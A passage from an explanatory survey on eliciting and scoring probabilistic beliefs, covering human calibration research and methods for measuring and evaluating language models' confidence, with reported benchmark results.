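Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, asked online participants to report probabilities under one of two payment methods, the binarized rule or probability matching, or in answer to a plain question with no payment for accuracy. Both payment methods took more time and effort than the plain question. Errors were also systematically larger under the binarized rule, and somewhat larger under probability matching. People who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under probability matching, but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the research, participants who found probability matching hard often put in more effort and became more accurate, which did not happen with the binarized rule.

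Asking people for credences without rewarding accuracy has faults too. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, an earlier online experiment, Burdea and Woon found no difference in average accuracy between the same two payment methods and a flat fee, but people on the flat fee more often gave an answer of exactly 50%. Some of them may have chosen 50% to avoid thinking about the question.

Charness and colleagues similarly concluded from their literature review that complicated payments do not systematically beat plain questions. They suspect that simple payments would do better than either, but few experiments have tested this. For example, an experimenter can ask how many of ten people will make a certain choice, and pay a fixed prize for a guess that is exactly right or within one. The evidence against payment isn't uniform, since Danz and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which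 paid reports did better than unpaid ones.

The clearest advantage of paid reports is that they better predict what the person will do. *Belief elicitation* compared five payment methods with unpaid questions in a simple two-player game. The five methods did about equally well, and the beliefs reported under each predicted participants' own choices better than unpaid reports did. Charness and colleagues report that in other games, people chose the best action given their stated beliefs roughly 60% to 80% of the time. Payment may bring reports closer to the credences that people act on. It may also make people more careful to report beliefs that fit the choices they have already made, which would improve the prediction without making the reports more accurate about what they believed when they chose.

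The choice of method therefore depends on the purpose. An economist who wants to explain someone's choices has some reason to pay people to report their beliefs, while someone who only wants an accurate number may do as well by simply asking.

### How well calibrated are people?

Even an honest report can be badly calibrated. In the standard experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions with two options and state their confidence from 50% to 100%. In experiments from the 1970s, people who said they were certain were right only about four times in five. Average confidence tends to be higher than accuracy on hard sets of questions and lower on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

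Some of the effect would appear even if nobody misjudged anything. Suppose a player has a 75% chance of answering any question correctly and always states 75%. By chance, the player gets 12 right on one set of twenty questions and 18 on another. A researcher who judges difficulty by the share of correct answers will call the first set hard and the second easy, and will find the player overconfident by 15 percentage points on the hard set and underconfident by 15 on the easy one. The researcher has used accuracy both to define difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, so luck alone produces the pattern.

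Random error in the reports has a similar effect, as the psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994. Suppose half of a player's credences are 0.6 and half are 0.8, and both are perfectly calibrated, but each report is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Every report of 0.9 then comes from a credence of 0.8, so only 80% of those answers are right and the player looks overconfident. Every report of 0.5 comes from a credence of 0.6, so the player looks underconfident on those answers, even though the errors across all the reports average zero.

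The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Rome is further north than New York, but many people think the reverse because New York is colder. Climate is usually a good guide to latitude, so a quiz full of such exceptions will make sensible people look overconfident. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues found that overconfidence disappeared when they drew questions at random from a natural set, such as pairs of German cities to compare by population.

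Joshua Klayman, Jack Soll and colleagues designed experiments in 1999 to separate these statistical effects from real errors of judgement. They found little general overconfidence on questions with two options, and no tendency for it to grow with difficulty. But people were markedly overconfident when asked for a range they were 90% sure contained the right answer. The hard-easy effect is therefore weak evidence that people misjudge how hard a question is, though statistical effects don't explain all overconfidence.

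The form of the question can also change the probabilities people report. When experimenters asked people only how likely they were to come first in a random group of four, the average answer was 38%, although the average chance must be 25%. That question has two possible outcomes, coming first or not, so 50% is a natural starting point. Asking about all four ranks lowers the starting point to 25% and leads to a very different conclusion about how overconfident people are.

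People can learn to be better calibrated. American weather forecasters give nearly perfectly calibrated probabilities of rain, helped by making the same kind of forecast every day and soon seeing the result. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people eleven sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback on their calibration. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. In a large forecasting tournament on world politics, less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by roughly 6% to 11%.

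Feedback helps only if it is informative. In experiments on visual judgements, researchers manipulated the feedback people received during training about how they compared with others. This changed people's later confidence but not their performance.

### Scoring an interval

Every method so far elicits a single number. Someone whose credence in rain is better represented by a credal set might prefer to report an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.8. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for such reports.

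It is difficult to score a range of probabilities. Under the squared penalty, a precise report of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. For a report of "0.6 to 0.8", we have to choose both penalties.

- If they are 0.10 and 0.50, the report of 0.7 is better whatever the weather, so nobody has a reason to report the interval.
- If they are 0.08 and 0.48, someone with a precise credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.20 for the interval and 0.21 for the truth. This person should pretend to be imprecise.
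- If they are 0.09 and 0.49, the two reports always have the same penalty, so nobody has a reason to prefer the true one.

Other pairs of penalties fail in the same way. The penalties for all the precise reports form a continuous curve. If the pair for an interval lies above the curve, some precise report is at least as good in both kinds of weather and better in one. If the pair lies below the curve, someone with a precise credence does better by reporting the interval. If it lies on the curve, the interval has the same penalties as a precise report.

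The philosopher Jim Joyce holds both that credences are rational because of their closeness to the truth and that sets of probabilities represent them best. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't keep both views.

The theorem does not rule out less direct methods. Schervish and colleagues keep an ordinary scoring rule for precise forecasts and ask which forecasts the person would accept. If the person accepts exactly those forecasts that are best according to at least one probability in their set, the accepted forecasts are that set. But which forecasts they accept depends on how they choose. Someone who minimises the worst expected squared penalty will accept only the number in their interval closest to 0.5. That is 0.6 for an interval from 0.6 to 0.8, and 0.5 for any interval that contains 0.5.

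Singh and colleagues instead take into account how the person using the forecast will act on it. That person might act on the average of the interval or prepare for the worst case, and these choices depend on different parts of the interval. If a random draw selects the choice used in scoring, and the forecaster knows only how likely each choice is, the forecaster does best only by reporting the true interval.

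## How is a language model's confidence measured?

Researchers can ask a language model how confident it is, as they would ask a person. They can also use methods that are impossible with a person, such as asking the model the same question a hundred times without it remembering its earlier answers, or reading the numbers it uses to compute its next word. These methods often produce different confidence scores for the same answer.

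Suppose we ask a small model for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.55, "the city of Paris" with probability 0.25 and "Lyon" with probability 0.20.

The choice of method depends partly on access to the model. Anyone who can send text to a model can ask for its confidence or ask the same question repeatedly. Other methods need the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't release, or its activations, the numbers its layers pass on as they process text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 methods, of which 11 needed only text and 16 needed token probabilities or activations.

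### The probability of the answer

The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the answer, which is 0.55 for "Paris". This understates the model's confidence in Paris, because another 0.25 goes to a different wording of the same answer.

Longer answers also tend to score lower, because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Some researchers therefore use the geometric mean, a kind of average probability per token. If "the city of Paris" has four tokens and a total probability of 0.25, its average is 0.25^(1/4), or 0.71. That is higher than the 0.55 for "Paris", which has one token, even though the model gives the longer answer less than half as often. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that such averages have worked in practice but have little theoretical justification. The effect on calibration varies by model. On ARC-Challenge, a set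 of multiple-choice science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B had an ECE of 0.576 with total probabilities and 0.383 with averages, while Microsoft's Phi-2 had 0.131 and 0.134.

A model may also give a sentence a high probability only because each word follows naturally from the ones before it, even if the sentence is false. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

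Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions that they answered with a single letter. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse. Comparing the listed answers seems to be easier for a model than judging whether any of them is right.

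### Asking the model to check an answer

To get a judgement of a single answer, Kadavath and colleagues used a method they called P(True):

1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt shows the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False.
3. The researchers read the probability that the model assigns to each option.

A common version of P(True), used in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" gets 0.72, "False" gets 0.08 and other tokens get the rest, P(True) is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. Splitting probability between wordings of the same answer matters less with this measure, because "Paris" and "the city of Paris" can both score highly. But the scores of rival answers need not add up to 1, so the model might give 0.90 to "Paris"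 and 0.40 to "Lyon".

Researchers who can't access a model's token probabilities can ask it the true-or-false question many times and count how often it replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tests both this method and the version that uses token probabilities.

When the prompt contained no solved examples, Kadavath and colleagues' models typically gave their own answers a P(True) near 50%, and calibration was poor. Adding examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. On ARC-Challenge, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* found that a true-or-false check was better calibrated than either version of the answer's probability. The check's ECE was 0.32–0.34 for the DeepSeek model and 0.06–0.08 for Phi-2,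 depending on the prompt.

A model may have too much confidence in its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a test for this that presents the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Any difference in confidence must then come from who appears to have given the answer.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. The target for our question would be about 0.80. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, its predictions had an AUROC of only 0.61 and were far too low. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training data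 raised the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.85.

P(IK) has the same value whether the model goes on to answer "Paris" or "Lyon". It also measures how likely the model is to answer correctly, which is not always the same as whether it knows the answer. For example, if the question asks for any composite number up to 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time, even if it doesn't know which numbers are composite.

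### Asking the same question repeatedly

We can estimate how often a model gives an answer by asking it the same question several times, even if we can't see its probabilities. If five runs produce "Paris" three times, "the city of Paris" once and "Lyon" once, four of the five answers mean Paris, so Paris has an agreement score of 0.8.

Five runs give only a rough estimate. Our model has a 0.8 chance of naming Paris, so all five answers will name it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the score will then be 1 instead of 0.8. The score also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely token, so the answers agree however uncertain the model is. A model that has learned a common misconception may also repeat it in every run, which gives a wrong answer a score of 1.

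Agreement can still be very informative. Xiong and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance, while agreement among five answers had an AUROC of 0.93. Averaged over five tasks, the AUROC was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.73 for agreement.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced a related score, semantic entropy. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and rises as the answers become more varied. For the three strings in our example it is

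−(0.55 ln 0.55 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.20 ln 0.20) ≈ 1.00 nat,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. To calculate semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers and use a smaller language model to compare them. If two answers imply each other in the context of the question, they go into one group. "Paris" and "the city of Paris" form a group with probability 0.80, and "Lyon" is left with 0.20. The entropy over meanings is

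−(0.80 ln 0.80 + 0.20 ln 0.20) ≈ 0.50 nat.

Half of the apparent uncertainty was only about wording. This result depends on correct grouping. If the comparison model failed to match the two wordings, the entropy would return to 1.00. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the automatic comparison was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages.

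Semantic entropy is calculated for a question as a whole, not for a particular answer. It is 0.50 whether our model replies "Paris" or "Lyon", and it would also be 0.50 for a model that preferred Lyon by 0.80 to 0.20. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains that it captures only the spread of one model's answers, and leaves out how much the answers would differ between models that fit the training data equally well.

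### Reading the activations

Researchers who can run a model themselves can train a classifier, or "probe", on its activations. They record the activations for many answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict the mark from the activations.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared several signals from Google's small Gemma 3 4B model on 1,000 trivia questions.

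| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence stated as a percentage | 0.55 |
| Entropy of the probabilities for the first token | 0.70 |
| Probes at six places in the model | 0.62 to 0.84 |

The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, so its reports were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. The best probe's score is slightly overstated because it is the highest of six on the test questions. Cacioli's main probe scored 0.81.

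Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples. But this version of self-consistency counts how many of the ten answers were correct, so calculating it requires the answer key. Ordinary agreement counts only how many answers match each other, so it doesn't require one. Probes need an answer key too, but only for the training questions. As with P(IK), a probe that works on one kind of question may fail on another.

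### Asking for a number

Asking the model for its confidence is the method that takes the least compute. Suppose our model answers "Paris" and outputs a confidence of 95%. That figure is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, so it can differ from an agreement score of 0.80, which measures how often the model answers "Paris".

If the model gives 10% confidence when it answers "Lyon", its stated confidence separates the right answer from the wrong one, which semantic entropy can't do. If it gives 95% again, the number doesn't help us choose between them, and the two reports are incoherent because France has only one capital. A method called DiNCo corrects for this by dividing the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in that answer and its rivals, which here gives 0.95/1.90, or 0.5.

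*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 was usually better calibrated than the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Xiong and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including maths and law, and got less encouraging results. Most stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 averaged an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63.

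Some newer models discriminate much better between right and wrong answers, but their reports still cluster on a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. The AUROC was 0.88 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although these tasks differ from those of Xiong and colleagues. GPT-5.2 stated exactly 95 in 42% of its answers, and Gemini stated 100 in 68%. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. This clustering limits how useful the reports can be, because no threshold can separate two answers with the same number.

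### How the prompt changes the number

Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for its confidence in several ways. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of each on trivia and science exam questions, with two sampling methods for comparison.

| Method | Trivia | Science |
|---|---|---|
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 |
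| One guess, with the probability requested in a second message | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| One guess with a phrase such as "likely" | 0.062 | 0.166 |
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 |
| Share of "True" replies when checking an answer | 0.164 | 0.312 |

Asking for several guesses made a large difference on the science questions. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. But the extra guesses hardly improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The science scores for one, two and four guesses were 0.744, 0.766 and 0.763 on a measure that rewards putting the right answers first. A stricter prompt requires the probabilities to add up to 1 and includes "none of the above". Our model might then report 0.75 for Paris, 0.15 for Lyon and 0.10 for anything else.

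The confidence a model should report depends on whether it is asked before or after it answers. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence beforehand concerns whether the model is likely to succeed, while confidence afterwards concerns the answer it gave. Our model names Paris 80% of the time, so it should ideally report 80% beforehand. If it then answers "Lyon", it should report close to zero. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures confidence beforehand by showing the model a question and telling it not to solve it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two kinds of confidence on 1,800 answers in each subject area. Confidence stated afterwards was usually better calibrated and better at predicting which answers were right. The gains were modest overall and largest in maths, where working through a problem can reveal how hard it is.

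The scale also affects how well a model's stated confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Dai and Wang found that, after adjusting for task difficulty, all the models they tested did this better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. On their index, where 1 means confidence uses all the information available in the task, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 60 to 100 made every model worse, because the reports bunched even more tightly near the top. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's reports were still multiples of five. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster made almost no difference.

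A model can also express its confidence in words, which must then be converted to probabilities. Tian and colleagues had ChatGPT choose from a list of phrases, which they converted using a survey of 123 people. This did slightly better on trivia, and clearly better on science, than asking for a single guess with a numerical probability, but for GPT-4 on trivia it did worse (0.051 against 0.024). If the model isn't given a list, a second model can score the hedges in its answer, as in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025). The result then also depends on how the second model scores words like "possibly".

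"How confident" and "how likely" may differ in meaning when the question is about a rejected answer, as with Bob and Barcelona. Tian and colleagues asked for the probability that each guess was correct, which suits a list of rival guesses. Other prompts combine the two wordings. Xiong and colleagues asked for the model's confidence and defined it in a note as how likely the model thought its answer was to be true. *Beyond Calibration* asks for a probability and then tells the model to reflect on its confidence. Results from these combined prompts can't show whether models treat the two questions differently.

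### When the model reasons first

As in the Darwin example, the answer's token probability is much less useful once a model has reasoned its way to a conclusion. Suppose our model's reasoning leads to Paris in 80% of runs and to Lyon in the rest, and that whichever city it then names has a probability of 0.99. The probability we want is an average over every piece of reasoning r that the model might have written:

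P(Paris | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(Paris | question, r)

If a model's reasoning favours Paris 80% of the time and Lyon 20% of the time, and Paris has a probability of 0.99 after the first kind of reasoning and 0.01 after the second, then the overall probability of Paris is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.79. A single run shows only the 0.99 for the city it names. There are too many possible pieces of reasoning to add up, but *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) approximates the sum by changing a few important tokens, one at a time. A simpler way to estimate it is to sample the whole response several times and count the final answers.

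*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of texts. When the models answered directly, their answer probabilities were more spread out the closer the mixture was to even. Under one training method, the confidence score fell from nearly 1 to below 0.25. When the models reasoned first, the score stayed near 1 for every mixture.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Researchers had a model reason and answer, then reason and answer again with the earlier text still in its context. After the first round, the model gave its answers probabilities close to 1. On another set of questions, answers, including wrong ones, tended to have higher probabilities when the reasoning mentioned them more often.

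The probability may also settle long before the reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the final answer's probability through each step of a model's reasoning. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it usually jumped from its starting level to its final level instead of rising gradually. That model settled on its final answer after 43% to 68% of the reasoning, depending on the task, and Google's Gemma 4 26B often did so after only 13% to 23%.

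Stated confidence also clusters in reasoning models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to maths problems.

### Comparing the methods

On short factual questions, token probabilities can still be better than stated confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave 1,000 four-option questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, then asked each model in a separate prompt to pick one of ten confidence categories, from "no chance" to "almost certain". The categories were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict when a model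 would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, so stated confidence contains some information that token probabilities don't.

Comparisons of ECE can mislead if accuracy also differs. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step on GSM8K, its ECE was only 0.064, but it had stated 100% for every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its ECE was low only because its accuracy was high. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found the same problem when comparing models. If two models always state 95%, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.35. The first model's reports are more trustworthy on those questions, but this doesn't show that it is better at adjusting its confidence to its chance of being right. When Yang and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the model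 that had looked better calibrated often came out worse.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. They tested two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions from each of four datasets. To keep accuracy as similar as they could across methods, they had the models reason step by step under every method. No method was best throughout, but those that compare several candidate answers and those that combine different signals generally did well.

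BSDetector, one of the combined methods, gives a weight of 0.7 to agreement among samples and 0.3 to the model's own rating of its answer. The rating counts as 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". If four of our model's five answers name Paris and it rates Paris "correct", the score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.86. The weights are a design choice, so we can't assume that 86% of answers with this score will be right.

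## How well calibrated is the confidence that models state?

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, but the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model and the questions. Michael and colleagues gave six tests to 11 models in a study whose main analyses were preregistered. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

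The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and all now have successors. The five reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

### How the choice of questions affects the average

The overall averages hide large differences between the tests. The table gives the mean of the 11 models' results on each.

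| Test | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ: science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN: questions about a passage | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ: true-or-false general knowledge | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR: logic puzzles | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval: guessing age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval: judging a supplied answer | 69% | 52% |

The models were underconfident by about nine points on the first two tests but overconfident by 25 on the logic puzzles. The headline figures also depend on how much weight each test gets. If all six tests count equally, average confidence is 80% and average accuracy is 73%. The average gap of nine points therefore describes these models on this mix of questions, and may not hold for a set of questions mainly about tax law.

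The same test can also be easy for one model and hard for another. On the logic puzzles, o3 was right 97% of the time and stated 82% confidence, while GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and stated 86%. Stated confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to which model to trust. Only 86 puzzles remained after the researchers removed any that a model had failed to answer in a usable form, but the difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

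For HaluEval, Michael and colleagues showed each model a supplied answer, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false. OpenAI's o3 gave an average probability of 54%, close to the share of answers that were correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 96%. But Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident on the science questions and the passages, so it did not generally tend to report high numbers.

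### LifeEval

On most tests, we know whether an answer was right but not how likely it was to be right. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to supply that probability. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

The correct probability comes from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. For each sex and age i, the tables give the chance qᵢ that someone who reaches that age will die before the next birthday. The chance that a person now aged a will live to age i is the product of the chances of surviving each year in between:

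Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ)(1 − qₐ₊₁) … (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

The chance of dying at age i is then Sᵢ × qᵢ. If a model guesses that someone will die at age k, with a margin of r years, its chance of being right is the sum of these values from k − r to k + r. For example, if it guesses that a 25-year-old man will die at 78, with a margin of five years, we add up his chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83.

At the hardest level, with a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. At the easiest level, with a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the chance of being right was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by only 46 percentage points between the two levels, while the chance of being right rose by 82.

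The reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150. The average correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Differences in accuracy can make comparisons of ECE misleading, but here they were small. Every model's average chance of being right was between 48% and 55%, and the best possible guesses would have reached only 57%.

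Some models may have recalled the life tables instead of estimating. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check each model's written reasoning for signs of recall. It found strong evidence of recall in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% from o3, and almost none from the two Claude Sonnet models. Among responses with no sign of recall, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models, though DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had fewer than 50 such responses each. The evidence from Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better because it had 692 such responses, on which its ECE was 0.037.

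Even so, we can't attribute the gap to reasoning alone. The reasoning models were also generally larger or newer, and the chat models were prompted to reason briefly too. The two groups had nearly the same average ECE on the science questions (0.06 and 0.07), and their averages on the general-knowledge questions were 0.10 and 0.12.

### Is the hard-easy pattern a fault?

People show the same hard-easy effect, though part of it can come from using accuracy to define which questions are hard. LifeEval rules out that explanation because the researchers set the difficulty in advance and take the chance of success from the tables. Random errors in the reports don't explain the result either, since errors that average zero would mostly cancel out within each difficulty level.

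Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy that responds less than accuracy does to changes in difficulty. Even a well-calibrated model's confidence can respond too little. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, but can't tell which are which. If the two kinds are equally common, it should state 70% every time. It is then perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but separating the two kinds will show it to be overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones. The model has poor discrimination, and lowering all of its reports would make its calibration worse.

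This could explain much of the pattern on trivia, where a question often gives no hint of how hard it is. It doesn't explain the pattern on LifeEval, because each question states the margin, and a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one. A model that barely lowers its confidence for the narrower margin makes little use of that information.

Models vary widely in how much they do this. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows as the best achievable chance of success falls. A score of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and 1 means roughly that confidence doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, stating about 80% confidence whatever the margin. Chat models averaged 0.73, reasoning models 0.17, and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.05. The hard-easy pattern on LifeEval was therefore a real fault in the chat models, but it was nearly absent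 in some reasoning models.

Bunched reports produce the same pattern. A model that states 90% for every answer will be overconfident by 30 points on a test where it gets 60% right, and underconfident by six points on one where it gets 96% right. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, one of the models whose reports rarely fell below 0.5, with rewards for both correct answers and calibrated confidence. After this training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two maths tests than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

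The preference for round numbers varied with the model and the task. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' reports were multiples of five, compared with 61% of the reasoning models'. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 18%, about what we would expect if it used every whole percentage equally often, but on the general-knowledge questions it was 74%. This is probably because a model can calculate a probability from survival rates on LifeEval, but has nothing to calculate with when answering a true-or-false question about deserts.

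### Newer models on ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest of which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions were about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The others asked for precise calculations, for particular words in well-known books, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right.

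The main measure was the Brier score. For comparison, the researchers used someone who guesses at random among the four options and always reports 25%. This person is right a quarter of the time, so the expected score is

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875.

Five models did worse than this baseline. The table shows them below the three best models and a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column gives accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score that each would have received by reporting overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer.

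| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
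| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Scoring worse than a random guesser is less bad than it sounds, because the guesser scores well by being usually wrong and reporting low confidence to match. A model that is right 67% of the time and always reports 67% confidence is just as well calibrated and much more useful, but it gets a worse score, 0.22. The constant report in the last column is a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did a little better than it, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about the same or slightly worse, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's reports were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

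Models with similar accuracy sometimes differed widely in calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, but their ECEs were 0.096 and 0.198. Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly more accurate than Opus 4.5 (76.0% against 74.5%), but its ECE was about half as large (0.069 against 0.141). Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort. Its score with high effort was 0.121, which is too close to the standard-effort score to rank the two.

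Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence is no longer universal. The questions about unknowable facts also did not fit the hard-easy pattern. They were the hardest for the human volunteer, who got 28% right, but the models were generally underconfident on them. The models tended to report 25%, although they guessed right more often than that. The prompt may have encouraged this by defining 25 as a random guess among the four options. Models can evidently lower their confidence when they recognise that they can't know the answer and have a suitable number to report.

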